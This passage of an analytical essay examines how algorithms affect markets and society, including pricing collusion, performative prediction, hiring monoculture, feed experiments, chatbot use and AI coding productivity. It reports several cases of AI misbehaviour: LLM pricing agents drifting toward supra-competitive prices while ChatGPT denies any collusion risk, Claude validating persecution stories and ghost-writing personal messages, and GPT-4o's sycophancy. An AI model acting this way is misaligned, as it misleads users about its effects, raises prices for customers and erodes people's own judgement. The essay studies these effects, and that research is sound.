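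This is better evidence about motive than prices alone, but the effect is rather small. The monopoly markup in this market is about twice the competitive one, so the inserted plan moved the price by about a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. That may understate the role of price-war fears, because the agents may already have been avoiding price wars. The inserted plan had a weaker effect on agents with the first prompt, and Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that those agents were inclined to avoid price wars even when their plans didn't mention them. If so, the plans didn't record everything that drove the prices.

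Asking the model directly would have been misleading. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, the answer was no. A cautious merchant and her competitors might all have believed that answer and used the model, and they could have ended up charging too much without intending to collude.

None of this required access to the model's weights, and nobody knows what in its training makes it avoid price wars. Interpretability might help a good deal here. A firm currently has to try out a prompt to learn how it will affect prices, but a researcher who understood the mechanism might be able to predict which wording would raise them. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold for GPT-5.2, a later model than the one they first tested.

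A US Justice Department official told companies that they cannot claim to take antitrust law seriously if nobody understands their pricing technology. That is a sensible demand, but meeting it wouldn't be enough in the Q-learning market. A manager there could read all 3,375 numbers in her own firm's table and still need her rival's table to know what customers would pay.

### Petrol stations in Germany

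Outside the laboratory, researchers usually know much less about the algorithms. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no access to the software and no list of the stations that used it, but they had detailed price records for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018.

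The researchers inferred adoption from how many times a day a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted abruptly within four weeks. About 30 percent of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017. Because stations that choose new software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, the researchers used adoption across a station's whole brand to separate the software's effect from the station's own circumstances.

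Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 9 percent on average. But stations with no competitor in their postcode had no significant increase. In places with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if one adopted and rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38 percent, if both did. Write M for the average margin, with 1 for a station that uses the software and 0 for one that doesn't. The part of the increase that belongs to the combination is

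M(1,1) − M(1,0) − M(0,1) + M(0,0),

and if the estimates are right, this is about 3.2 cents, the entire effect. In the version that Assad and colleagues published in 2024, the same pattern holds for places with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

Studying one station's software, or the effect of one station in a town installing it, would not have revealed this. Earlier theory was also inconclusive. Assad and colleagues mention some models in which algorithms collude and others in which better demand forecasts give firms more reason to cut prices.

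Margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted, and stations in those places became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once. That fits Calvano and colleagues' account of programs that gradually learn to punish. It does not prove collusion, since researchers have also shown that pricing algorithms can raise prices without it, and Assad and colleagues know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by the companies involved. Customers paid more whether or not the algorithms colluded. The mechanism is uncertain here, but the effect is much better established. In the Q-learning experiment, by contrast, the researchers had the whole mechanism but could not say how it would behave in a real market.

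### Unknowable effects or unseen connections

These cases suggest that the effects were knowable. Once Eisen had both multipliers, he could predict the sellers' prices to five significant digits. Calvano and colleagues learned how their programs behaved by running them, and Assad and colleagues measured margins in real towns. The Flash Crash is the least settled case, but regulators could still reconstruct most of the sequence of events from trading records.

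It is more accurate to say that nobody had looked at the connections in time, though this doesn't fully cover every case. Eisen's booksellers didn't know each other's rules. The mutual fund company didn't know how many people would still be willing to buy, and it could not have learned that from anybody's code. In the Q-learning experiment, the researchers knew both the rules and the market, but they still had to run the computation, because people can't always work out the result by reading a complete description of the parts and their connections.

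None of these cases refutes the claim that knowing how an algorithm works inside adds nothing. The book case comes closest, because the two pricing rules together account for the effect exactly, but Eisen inferred those rules from the prices. Someone who had seen both rules before the sellers switched them on could have warned of the effect before the first million-dollar listing.

People also remember these stories because they are strange. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Nobody writes about the pairs of programs that settled on an ordinary price. Eisen thinks it very unlikely that he stumbled on the only spiral, and he is probably right, but we don't know whether such spirals affected one book in a thousand or one in ten million. Likewise, in the year before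 the Flash Crash, traders ran two other single-day sales of E-minis at least as large as the one on 6 May, and neither is famous. The book and the crash therefore show that known rules can combine in surprising ways, but they are almost no evidence of how often this happens.

This problem affects the pricing studies less. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and reported the averages, and Assad and colleagues used every petrol station in Germany. But both groups were looking for collusion, and most uses of algorithms have not been studied this closely.

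It is harder to say how well lessons from a rule with one multiplier apply to a model with billions of weights. In one respect the simple cases are more convincing, because two people can each understand their own pricing rule perfectly and still end up asking $23.7 million for a book. Understanding a large model perfectly therefore won't by itself prevent this kind of accident. Large models also respond to far more of their surroundings, including a few words in a prompt, so there are more connections to overlook.

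On the other hand, a language model might identify $23.7 million as an absurd price for a book about flies. The instructions for Fish and colleagues' agents also warned against very high prices, a check that Eisen's booksellers forgot to include. And profnath's simple program was never going to multiply by 0.9983 during testing and by something else afterwards, so this case doesn't show how much people would gain from being able to see inside a model that might behave differently after testing.

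## How people's responses and shared use change a model's effects

The two booksellers' prices spiralled because each program responded to the other. People respond to programs too. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a theory of predictions that change what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", does something instead of describing something.

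People's responses to a prediction can also make it false. In an example from *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), a navigation system predicts congestion on a road, drivers avoid that road, and the congestion never appears.

### When retraining settles down

Machine learning usually assumes that a model doesn't affect the source of its data. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people live with a model whose adjustable quantities are θ. When predictions become less accurate, a developer will usually retrain the model on recent data. But the old model helped produce those data, and the new model will change the distribution again. A stable point is a model that is optimal for the data it brings about, so retraining returns the same model.

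Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining approaches a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. The distributions that two models bring about differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. The other two symbols describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change, and γ is the minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model changes. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining may never settle.

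Suppose the model is a single number θ, its prediction of an average outcome, and people respond to the prediction so that the average outcome becomes 10 + εθ. If training minimises the squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The number that minimises squared error is the average, so each round of retraining replaces θ with

θ′ = 10 + εθ.

With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of 10, the predictions run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and approach 20. At 20, the average outcome is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining changes nothing. With ε = 1.2, the predictions run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 and grow without limit.

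Anyone can understand this model completely, because it is the average of the last round's outcomes. Developers fit it the same way in both cases. Only the public's response differs, and that difference determines whether the predictions settle or diverge. This is close to the Lucas critique, with a model in place of a government's policy.

A stable model is not always the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and their formula also works for an invented bank. Suppose that without predictions, 70 percent of one group of borrowers and 30 percent of another would default, and that predictions push the rates further apart. With a moderate response (ε = 0.2), the stable model predicts 75 and 25 percent, and those are the rates that occur. A model that predicts 83 and 17 percent is wrong about both groups, since the actual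 rates become 77 and 23 percent. Yet its average squared error is lower, because its more extreme predictions make individual borrowers easier to predict. A bank that cared only about this measure of accuracy would have a reason to use the second model, even though it causes more defaults in the first group.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. So people's responses make accuracy a poor guide to whether a model is doing any good, though they don't by themselves make its social effects unknowable.

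### Ten employers and one model

A model's effects also depend on how many organisations use it. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model on the same information, the chance is one in ten.

If 1,000 qualified people apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them, there will be about 1,000 wrongful rejections. Independent employers spread these over about 650 people, most of whom still have many other chances. If the employers share a model, all ten reject the same 100 people. Researchers call this pattern outcome homogenisation, and they call the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or similar algorithms algorithmic monoculture. Auditing one employer would not reveal the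 difference, because its error rate is the same either way.

The example leaves out how many people the employers need to hire. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people end up jobless whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the next firm may hire the runner-up. They also find no general reason to expect a shared algorithm to shut out a whole race or gender more often than separate ones. An extreme bias would do more harm if every firm shared it, but separate algorithms can also leave a group jobless through many smaller disagreements.

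This is a good reply for hiring, where rejecting one person leaves the job open for someone else. It seems weaker for loans and much weaker for medicine. If ten hospitals use the same model and it misses a patient's cancer, no other patient gains from the mistake, and a second opinion from another of those hospitals would help very little.

### When a better algorithm makes hiring worse

Sharing an algorithm can also hurt the employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

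The theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to use whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it.

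When both firms use the same algorithm, the firm that hires second loses the benefit of an independent ranking and always gets the algorithm's second choice. If it ranked the candidates itself, it might disagree with the first firm about who is best, and its own first choice would then still be available.

Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to a firm. In the Mallows model, a standard way to describe imperfect rankings, each additional pair in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for the firms' own rankings and 2.2 for the algorithm's, a firm ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time.

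If both firms use their own rankings, each hires someone worth 62.1 on average. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, it gets 64.1 and its rival drops to 61.4. The rival can improve its result by switching too, but then both firms get 61.9, less than they started with. Both could understand every step of the algorithm and still make these choices, because each firm does better by switching whether or not the other does.

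The loss in this example is tiny, but Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example in which it is about 4 percent. Their conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates when the errors in candidates' scores follow a Gaussian or Laplace distribution, but they can fail with 15 candidates and Laplace errors. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm has no effect beyond that of the algorithm's accuracy. Both firms gain from using the algorithm if it is accurate enough.

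Raghavan, who helped formalise the worry about algorithmic monoculture, has since become one of its critics. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), he and Hedden report that when firms can choose freely whether to share an algorithm, the best possible total result is at most twice what they achieve, and usually much closer to it. They conclude that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market they study.

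Hedden and Raghavan also simulated a shared algorithm that averages every firm's separate estimate of each candidate. It chose slightly better candidates than firms with separate rankings, and both chose better than an ordinary shared algorithm. This suggests that the loss comes from discarding independent information, not from sharing an algorithm. But someone would have to pay for the separate estimates, and a firm that can buy one good ranking cheaply may see little reason to do so.

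### Three million job applicants

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) formally defined outcome homogenisation and tested whether systems built from shared components tend to fail the same people. Their results were mixed for foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. At that time, nobody had followed real applicants across employers that used the same supplier.

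*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current employees from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

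Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues compared such rates with a baseline that keeps each position's rejection rate but assumes that the decisions are independent. However many positions people applied to, more of them got only rejections than expected under the baseline. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But to have less than a 0.1 percent chance of rejection by all, an applicant would need to apply to 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

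Few applicants were scored by exactly the same model at two employers, but the models used the same information. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly one afternoon could therefore have those results count in every application during that time. A full explanation of one employer's model would show how it scored the games, but not that other employers were using the same results.

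It is harder to say how much of the excess is unfair. The study doesn't test whether the games predict how well people do a job, and some applicants may have been poor candidates for most of the positions they chose. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independence is a realistic baseline because rejections closely matched it in an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. But the researchers had made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing apart from traits such as race and gender, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Independent employers who noticed those differences would also reject some of the same people more often than chance. So the 4 percent measures how concentrated rejection was, and only part of it may come from sharing a supplier.

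### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

An employer may not avoid monoculture by choosing a model from a different company, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

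Kim and colleagues then used 20 language models to rank real CVs for simulated employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been random and independent, about 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the 20 percent may have had unsuitable CVs.

The results looked different when each employer had one job to fill. When all the firms used one model, applicants who found work were most likely to get it at a firm they preferred, because those the model rated highest received several offers and could choose. Firms did worst in that case and best with each company's latest model. The latest models were more alike than a random selection, but they were also more accurate. They dated from around 2024. If more accurate models still make more similar mistakes, today's may be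 more alike, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question what such agreement means. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones right. Each model is right 60 percent of the time overall. A simple baseline would expect them to be both right or both wrong on

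0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent

of the questions. In fact they will match on 70 percent, even if neither has anything to do with the other, because both find the same questions hard.

When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer, much of the apparent monoculture disappeared, and for some pairs of models the correlation turned slightly negative. But their method has to infer difficulty from the models' mistakes, so if all the models share a blind spot, it may treat the questions affected as hard. For example, when they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, and the correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. On a broader set of models, they found clusters that matched developers and origins better than any difference in subject, which they take as evidence of some real monoculture.

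When ten models reject the same applicant, she gets no interview whatever the cause, but how to help her depends on the cause. If the models make the same mistake because they share training data, a differently trained model might rate her higher. If her CV is hard to judge because it leaves out relevant information, employers need to ask her for more information.

Copies of the same model are a simpler case. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents built from one model forecast the answers to 50 questions. If N agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

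N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For copies of the same model ρ was about 0.68, so ten agents were worth about 1.4. Together they were right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one agent alone. The margin of error was about 5 points, so the group may not really have been worse, but it had no visible advantage.

### Can these effects be measured?

A defender of more conventional research could reply that all of this can be studied with ordinary data. In the one-number example, two rounds of data are enough to find ε. When the prediction rises from 10 to 15, the average outcome rises from 15 to 17.5, so ε is 2.5/5 = 0.5 and the stable point is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. The calculation does require records of what people did, which nobody could get from the model.

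If five of the ten employers share a model and the other five make independent errors, the chance that all ten wrongly reject a given applicant is one in a million. A regulator could work this out from ordinary data by asking the employers which supplier they use and how often they make mistakes.

Researchers have begun to make such measurements outside the laboratory. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how to measure a platform's "performative power", its ability to change what people do by changing its algorithm. In a 2024 experiment on online search, a browser extension randomly rearranged people's results so that researchers could see how the order affected their clicks. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related problem of detecting, from a stream of data, whether a model's own predictions are changing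 that data. There are still few field measurements compared with theorems, but they support the view that these effects can be known with other data.

That view is right about effects that stay the same for long enough. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, whenever somebody deploys it. But people's responses to a model may change over time as they learn to game it, stop trusting it, or read about somebody else's bad experience with it.

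Suppose a company wants to estimate ε by giving two groups of people predictions that differ by 1. If individual outcomes typically vary by 20 either way, the company needs about 80,000 people in each group to estimate ε to within about 0.1. At 1,000 people per group per week, that takes a year and a half. If people change how they respond every few months, the estimate will be out of date by the time it is finished. The company could finish in about three weeks by making the predictions differ by 5, but it would be deliberately giving many people worse predictions, and they might respond differently to such a large change.

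Small errors in estimating ε also matter more when the response is strong. The stable point in the example is 10/(1 − ε), which is 100 if ε is 0.9 and 500 if ε is 0.98. With an estimate of 0.95, give or take 0.1, the company couldn't tell whether retraining would settle. The definition of ε also covers every possible pair of models, so measuring the response to two of them gives only a minimum value for ε. The response to a model nobody has tried could be much stronger.

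Market share can also mislead because ten employers with ten different suppliers may still be using models that make many of the same mistakes. Measuring those mistakes requires knowing the right answers, and employers rarely learn how well the people they rejected would have done. It also requires access to company records. Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics only because the company gave them its records, and that access ended in December 2025.

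Researchers can't find ε by studying the inside of a model, because people's responses aren't in the weights, but they could learn about mistakes that models share. Kim and colleagues mention recent work finding that different language models represent information in similar ways, and suggest that this might explain why their errors coincide. If researchers found the same internal cause of an error in two companies' models, they could predict that both would fail on a kind of CV that was new to both. That would help an employer who wants an independent second opinion decide whether to buy the second model.

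## Measuring the effects of AI without looking inside it

Researchers can learn a lot about an AI system's effects without knowing how it works internally. If they choose at random who gets the system, the two groups will be alike on average in every other way, so a large difference that appears later is probably an effect of the system. Where they can't randomise, they can compare people before and after they start using AI, or compare jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks with jobs in which it can do few.

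### Turning a feed's algorithm off and on

Facebook and Instagram use predictive models to choose which posts each person sees. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to test how this affects users. Their experiment, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), included more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. The researchers gave a random subset a feed that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw fewer posts with uncivil language.

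Over the following three months, the change of feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Related experiments with Meta reduced the number of reshared posts, or of posts from like-minded people, and these did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

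The dispute over these results is about the comparison group. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, recounts how five social scientists objected that the study had ignored 63 temporary changes Meta made to Facebook's algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. As a hypothetical example, untrustworthy sources might supply 8 percent of the posts in the normal algorithmic feed, 6 percent in the newest-first feed and 4 percent in the emergency version of the algorithmic feed. An experiment during the emergency would then find that the algorithm reduces exposure to untrustworthy sources compared with the newest-first feed, while the same experiment in a normal month would find that it increases exposure.

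Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. The random assignment still worked, so the study is good evidence about the feed Meta was running at the time, but that feed was unusual. With a dated list of changes to the algorithm, readers could have seen which feed the experiment had tested without anyone having to reverse-engineer a neural network.

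Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have been less reassuring. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* asked users how they felt about each political side after reading individual tweets. Users felt worse about the other side after reading tweets picked by the engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets from a newest-first feed. This was an immediate reaction, and the study does not show whether it lasts.

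Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders the posts. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to such experiments. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) ran one for ten days with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. Moving hostile partisan posts up or down the feed changed people's feelings about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment was too short to show what ten years of such posts would do.

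A larger experiment on X, by Gauthier and colleagues, ran for seven weeks in 2023 and appeared in *Nature* in 2026. People who switched from the newest-first feed to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on several issues, but people who switched the other way did not move back. A likely reason, the researchers found, is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. If something similar happened on Facebook, Meta's experiment could have found no effect because the algorithm had already shaped whom people followed for years before the experiment turned it off. This is a guess, since the platforms and the years differ, and the X experiment found no effect on affective polarisation in either direction.

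### Trials and conversation logs

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the best-known chatbot trial, which OpenAI and MIT ran for four weeks with 981 people. The participants sent over 300,000 messages, about eleven a day each. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

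People who used voice seemed somewhat less lonely and dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, but this advantage faded among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. It is therefore much better evidence about the difference between voice and text than about whether chatbots make people lonely.

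A trial of this size is also poorly suited to detecting rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a sample of 981 would have about a 37 percent chance of including nobody it harmed. Researchers need far more conversations to find rare cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation might weaken a person's hold on her own beliefs, values or actions. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution, and in others it wrote whole personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

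Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were much more common in those about relationships or lifestyle. Users rated the worrying conversations more highly than others, and a similar preference helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A log can show that a user asked Claude to write a message to her sister and seemed grateful for the result, but because it ends with the conversation, it usually can't show whether she sent the message or regretted it. Sharma and colleagues therefore use the term "disempowerment potential".

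They also found that such conversations became more common over time. Users may have begun to ask more personal questions, or newer models may have answered the same questions differently. In the earlier formula for false answers, the first would be a change in p and the second a change in q. Researchers could learn a good deal about which changed by giving each version of the model the same set of old opening messages, which holds p fixed for at least the first reply. Later replies are harder to compare because what a person writes next depends on the answer she got.

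### Twice the code, a third more software

Companies keep detailed records of what programmers do, so software is one of the few fields in which researchers can follow AI's effect from a single task through to people using the product. In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review) they completed. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

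That figure includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the part linked to AI, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design:

effect = change among developers who started using AI − change among colleagues whose use stayed the same.

With each calendar month treated separately, AI use at the level of April 2026 was associated with 1.46 times as many pull requests. About 12 percent came when a developer first adopted the tools, and the rest built up with use. The later increase is less certain, because productive developers may use AI more for other reasons. The estimated average effect also depends on the method. The simplest method put it at 42 percent over the whole period after adoption, and one of the more cautious methods put it at about 14 percent.

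Employees don't seem to have split pull requests to raise the count, although making a number a target gives people a reason to game it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Reviewing did not keep up, with 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 percent. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, although that measure would not include faults that take a year to surface.

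Counting pull requests does not measure how much new software people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Those who had adopted all three generations of AI tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes), which is the often-quoted 180 percent increase. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases. More new apps have appeared in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of them.

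Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by bottlenecks. Each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two can't replace each other at all. If we give both equal weight, for illustration, a stage's output is

Y = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the output of the previous stage and H is human effort, and both equal 1 before AI. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it only to 1.26. If people could also do 2.8 times as much reviewing and testing, Y would rise to 2.8.

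Even if an engineer understood a coding model perfectly, she couldn't work out from it how many hours her colleagues have to review code. But she might be able to identify code from the model that they could safely leave unreviewed, and that would ease the bottleneck. Interpretability would then change the social effect without explaining it. People don't use the extra apps, perhaps because the apps are bad or because people haven't discovered them yet. The marketplace data can't distinguish between these explanations.

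### Young workers and two overlapping causes

The effect of AI on jobs is harder to isolate than its effect on code. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 instead of 110, starting from 100).

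Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI rather than dismissed more of them. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, as one would expect if AI caused it.

But several other things that happened at around the same time may also have contributed to the shortfall. Interest rates, which economists at Google blamed (Fortune, 2026), probably explain little of it, because adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them hardly changes the estimate. Adjusting for education changes it much more. In the sample that goes back to 2018, the estimated shortfall drops from 18 percent to 9 percent when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. It isn't clear which figure is better. If something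 else hurt young graduates, the smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI. But if AI is good at what people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose remote work as the main alternative to AI in explaining why the junior share of new hires has fallen. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire them. Using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries, they show that the jobs AI can do are largely the jobs people can do from home. Rankings of jobs by exposure to AI and by exposure to remote work have a correlation of 0.77. Separately, each kind of exposure predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they put both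 into one regression, the effect of remote work remains and the effect of AI mostly disappears.

A correlation of 0.77 is high enough to make an effect of remote work look like a large effect of AI. Suppose remote work caused the whole 5-point fall and AI caused none of it. If we treat 0.77 as an ordinary correlation between two equally scaled measures, a study that looked only at AI would still find a fall of about 0.77 × 5, or nearly 4 points.

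The timing in Lambert and Schindler's data also favours remote work as the explanation for the relative decline in junior hiring. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that their figures show the decline beginning in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. A study by the economist Joshua Mask offers some independent support. According to Temple University (2026), he found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less than others, while those in occupations exposed to AI showed no consistent harm.

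The best way to separate the effects of AI and remote work is to find jobs affected by only one of them. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are highly exposed to AI but mostly can't work from home. Among jobs like these, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find slower employment growth for young workers in the more exposed occupations, which remote work can't easily explain. They also applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. The disagreement may therefore come from the data, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls while Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and advertisements.

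The payroll sample also has problems. It contains few small firms, and between 2022 and 2024 it showed a gap of about 13 percent between the most and least exposed young workers, compared with only 2 percent in a national survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of AI, and Lambert and Schindler leave open the possibility that there is one. Young people's prospects seem to have worsened in many jobs that AI can do, but it is still unclear how much of this is due to AI. Even a complete explanation of how every model on the market works would not settle the question, because it would not show how much of the change is due to working from home.

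### When the comparison group feels the effect too

All these comparisons assume that one person's treatment doesn't change another person's outcome. When it does, statisticians call it interference. Write Y(z, s) for the average outcome of people whose own treatment is z (1 with the system, 0 without it) when a share s of everyone else has it. An experiment measures

Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)

at whatever s happens to be. But people who ask what a system has done to society usually want

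Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0),

the difference between a world in which everyone has it and a world in which nobody does. The two are equal only if other people's use makes no difference.

In the Meta experiment, s, the share of users with the algorithmic feed, was close to 1, because almost everybody else still had it. A user with the newest-first feed was therefore reading posts by people who had learned what the algorithm rewards. Suppose a user's polarisation score equals 50 + z + 10s, where z is 1 if that user has the algorithmic feed and 0 if not. The experiment would find an effect of 1 point, although the algorithm's full effect would be 11 points. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this limitation. A larger sample of individual users would not remove it.

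Interference can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose every developer on a software team completes 20 pull requests a month. Half of them adopt AI and rise to 26 each, while the other half spend so much time reviewing the extra code that they drop to 18 each. The difference-in-differences estimate is 6 − (−2) = 8, although the average developer completes only 2 more than before. Something like this could have happened at the company He and colleagues studied, where the load on each reviewer doubled.

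The same doubt applies to the job figures, because a gap between exposed and other jobs can appear without anyone being out of work. If 100 young people would have taken exposed jobs and 100 would have taken other jobs, but 10 of the first group take other jobs instead, the totals become 90 and 110, an 18 percent gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that workers did not start switching much between more and less exposed jobs, but someone looking for a first job can choose a different one without switching. In their sample, employment of everyone aged 22 to 25 was only about 2 percent below its November 2022 level, so some of the 19 percent may reflect young people who work elsewhere, perhaps in jobs they like less. The comparison could also understate AI's effect, since it would miss a 5 percent reduction in hiring that occurred in every occupation.

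The usual remedy is to randomise larger units, such as whole teams or towns. This captures the effects that people in the same town have on one another. Researchers used natural variation between towns in a similar way when they compared German towns where one of two petrol stations had adopted pricing software with towns where both had. But this method can't capture effects that spread between towns, and it can't measure effects on the whole economy because there is no second economy to use as a control.

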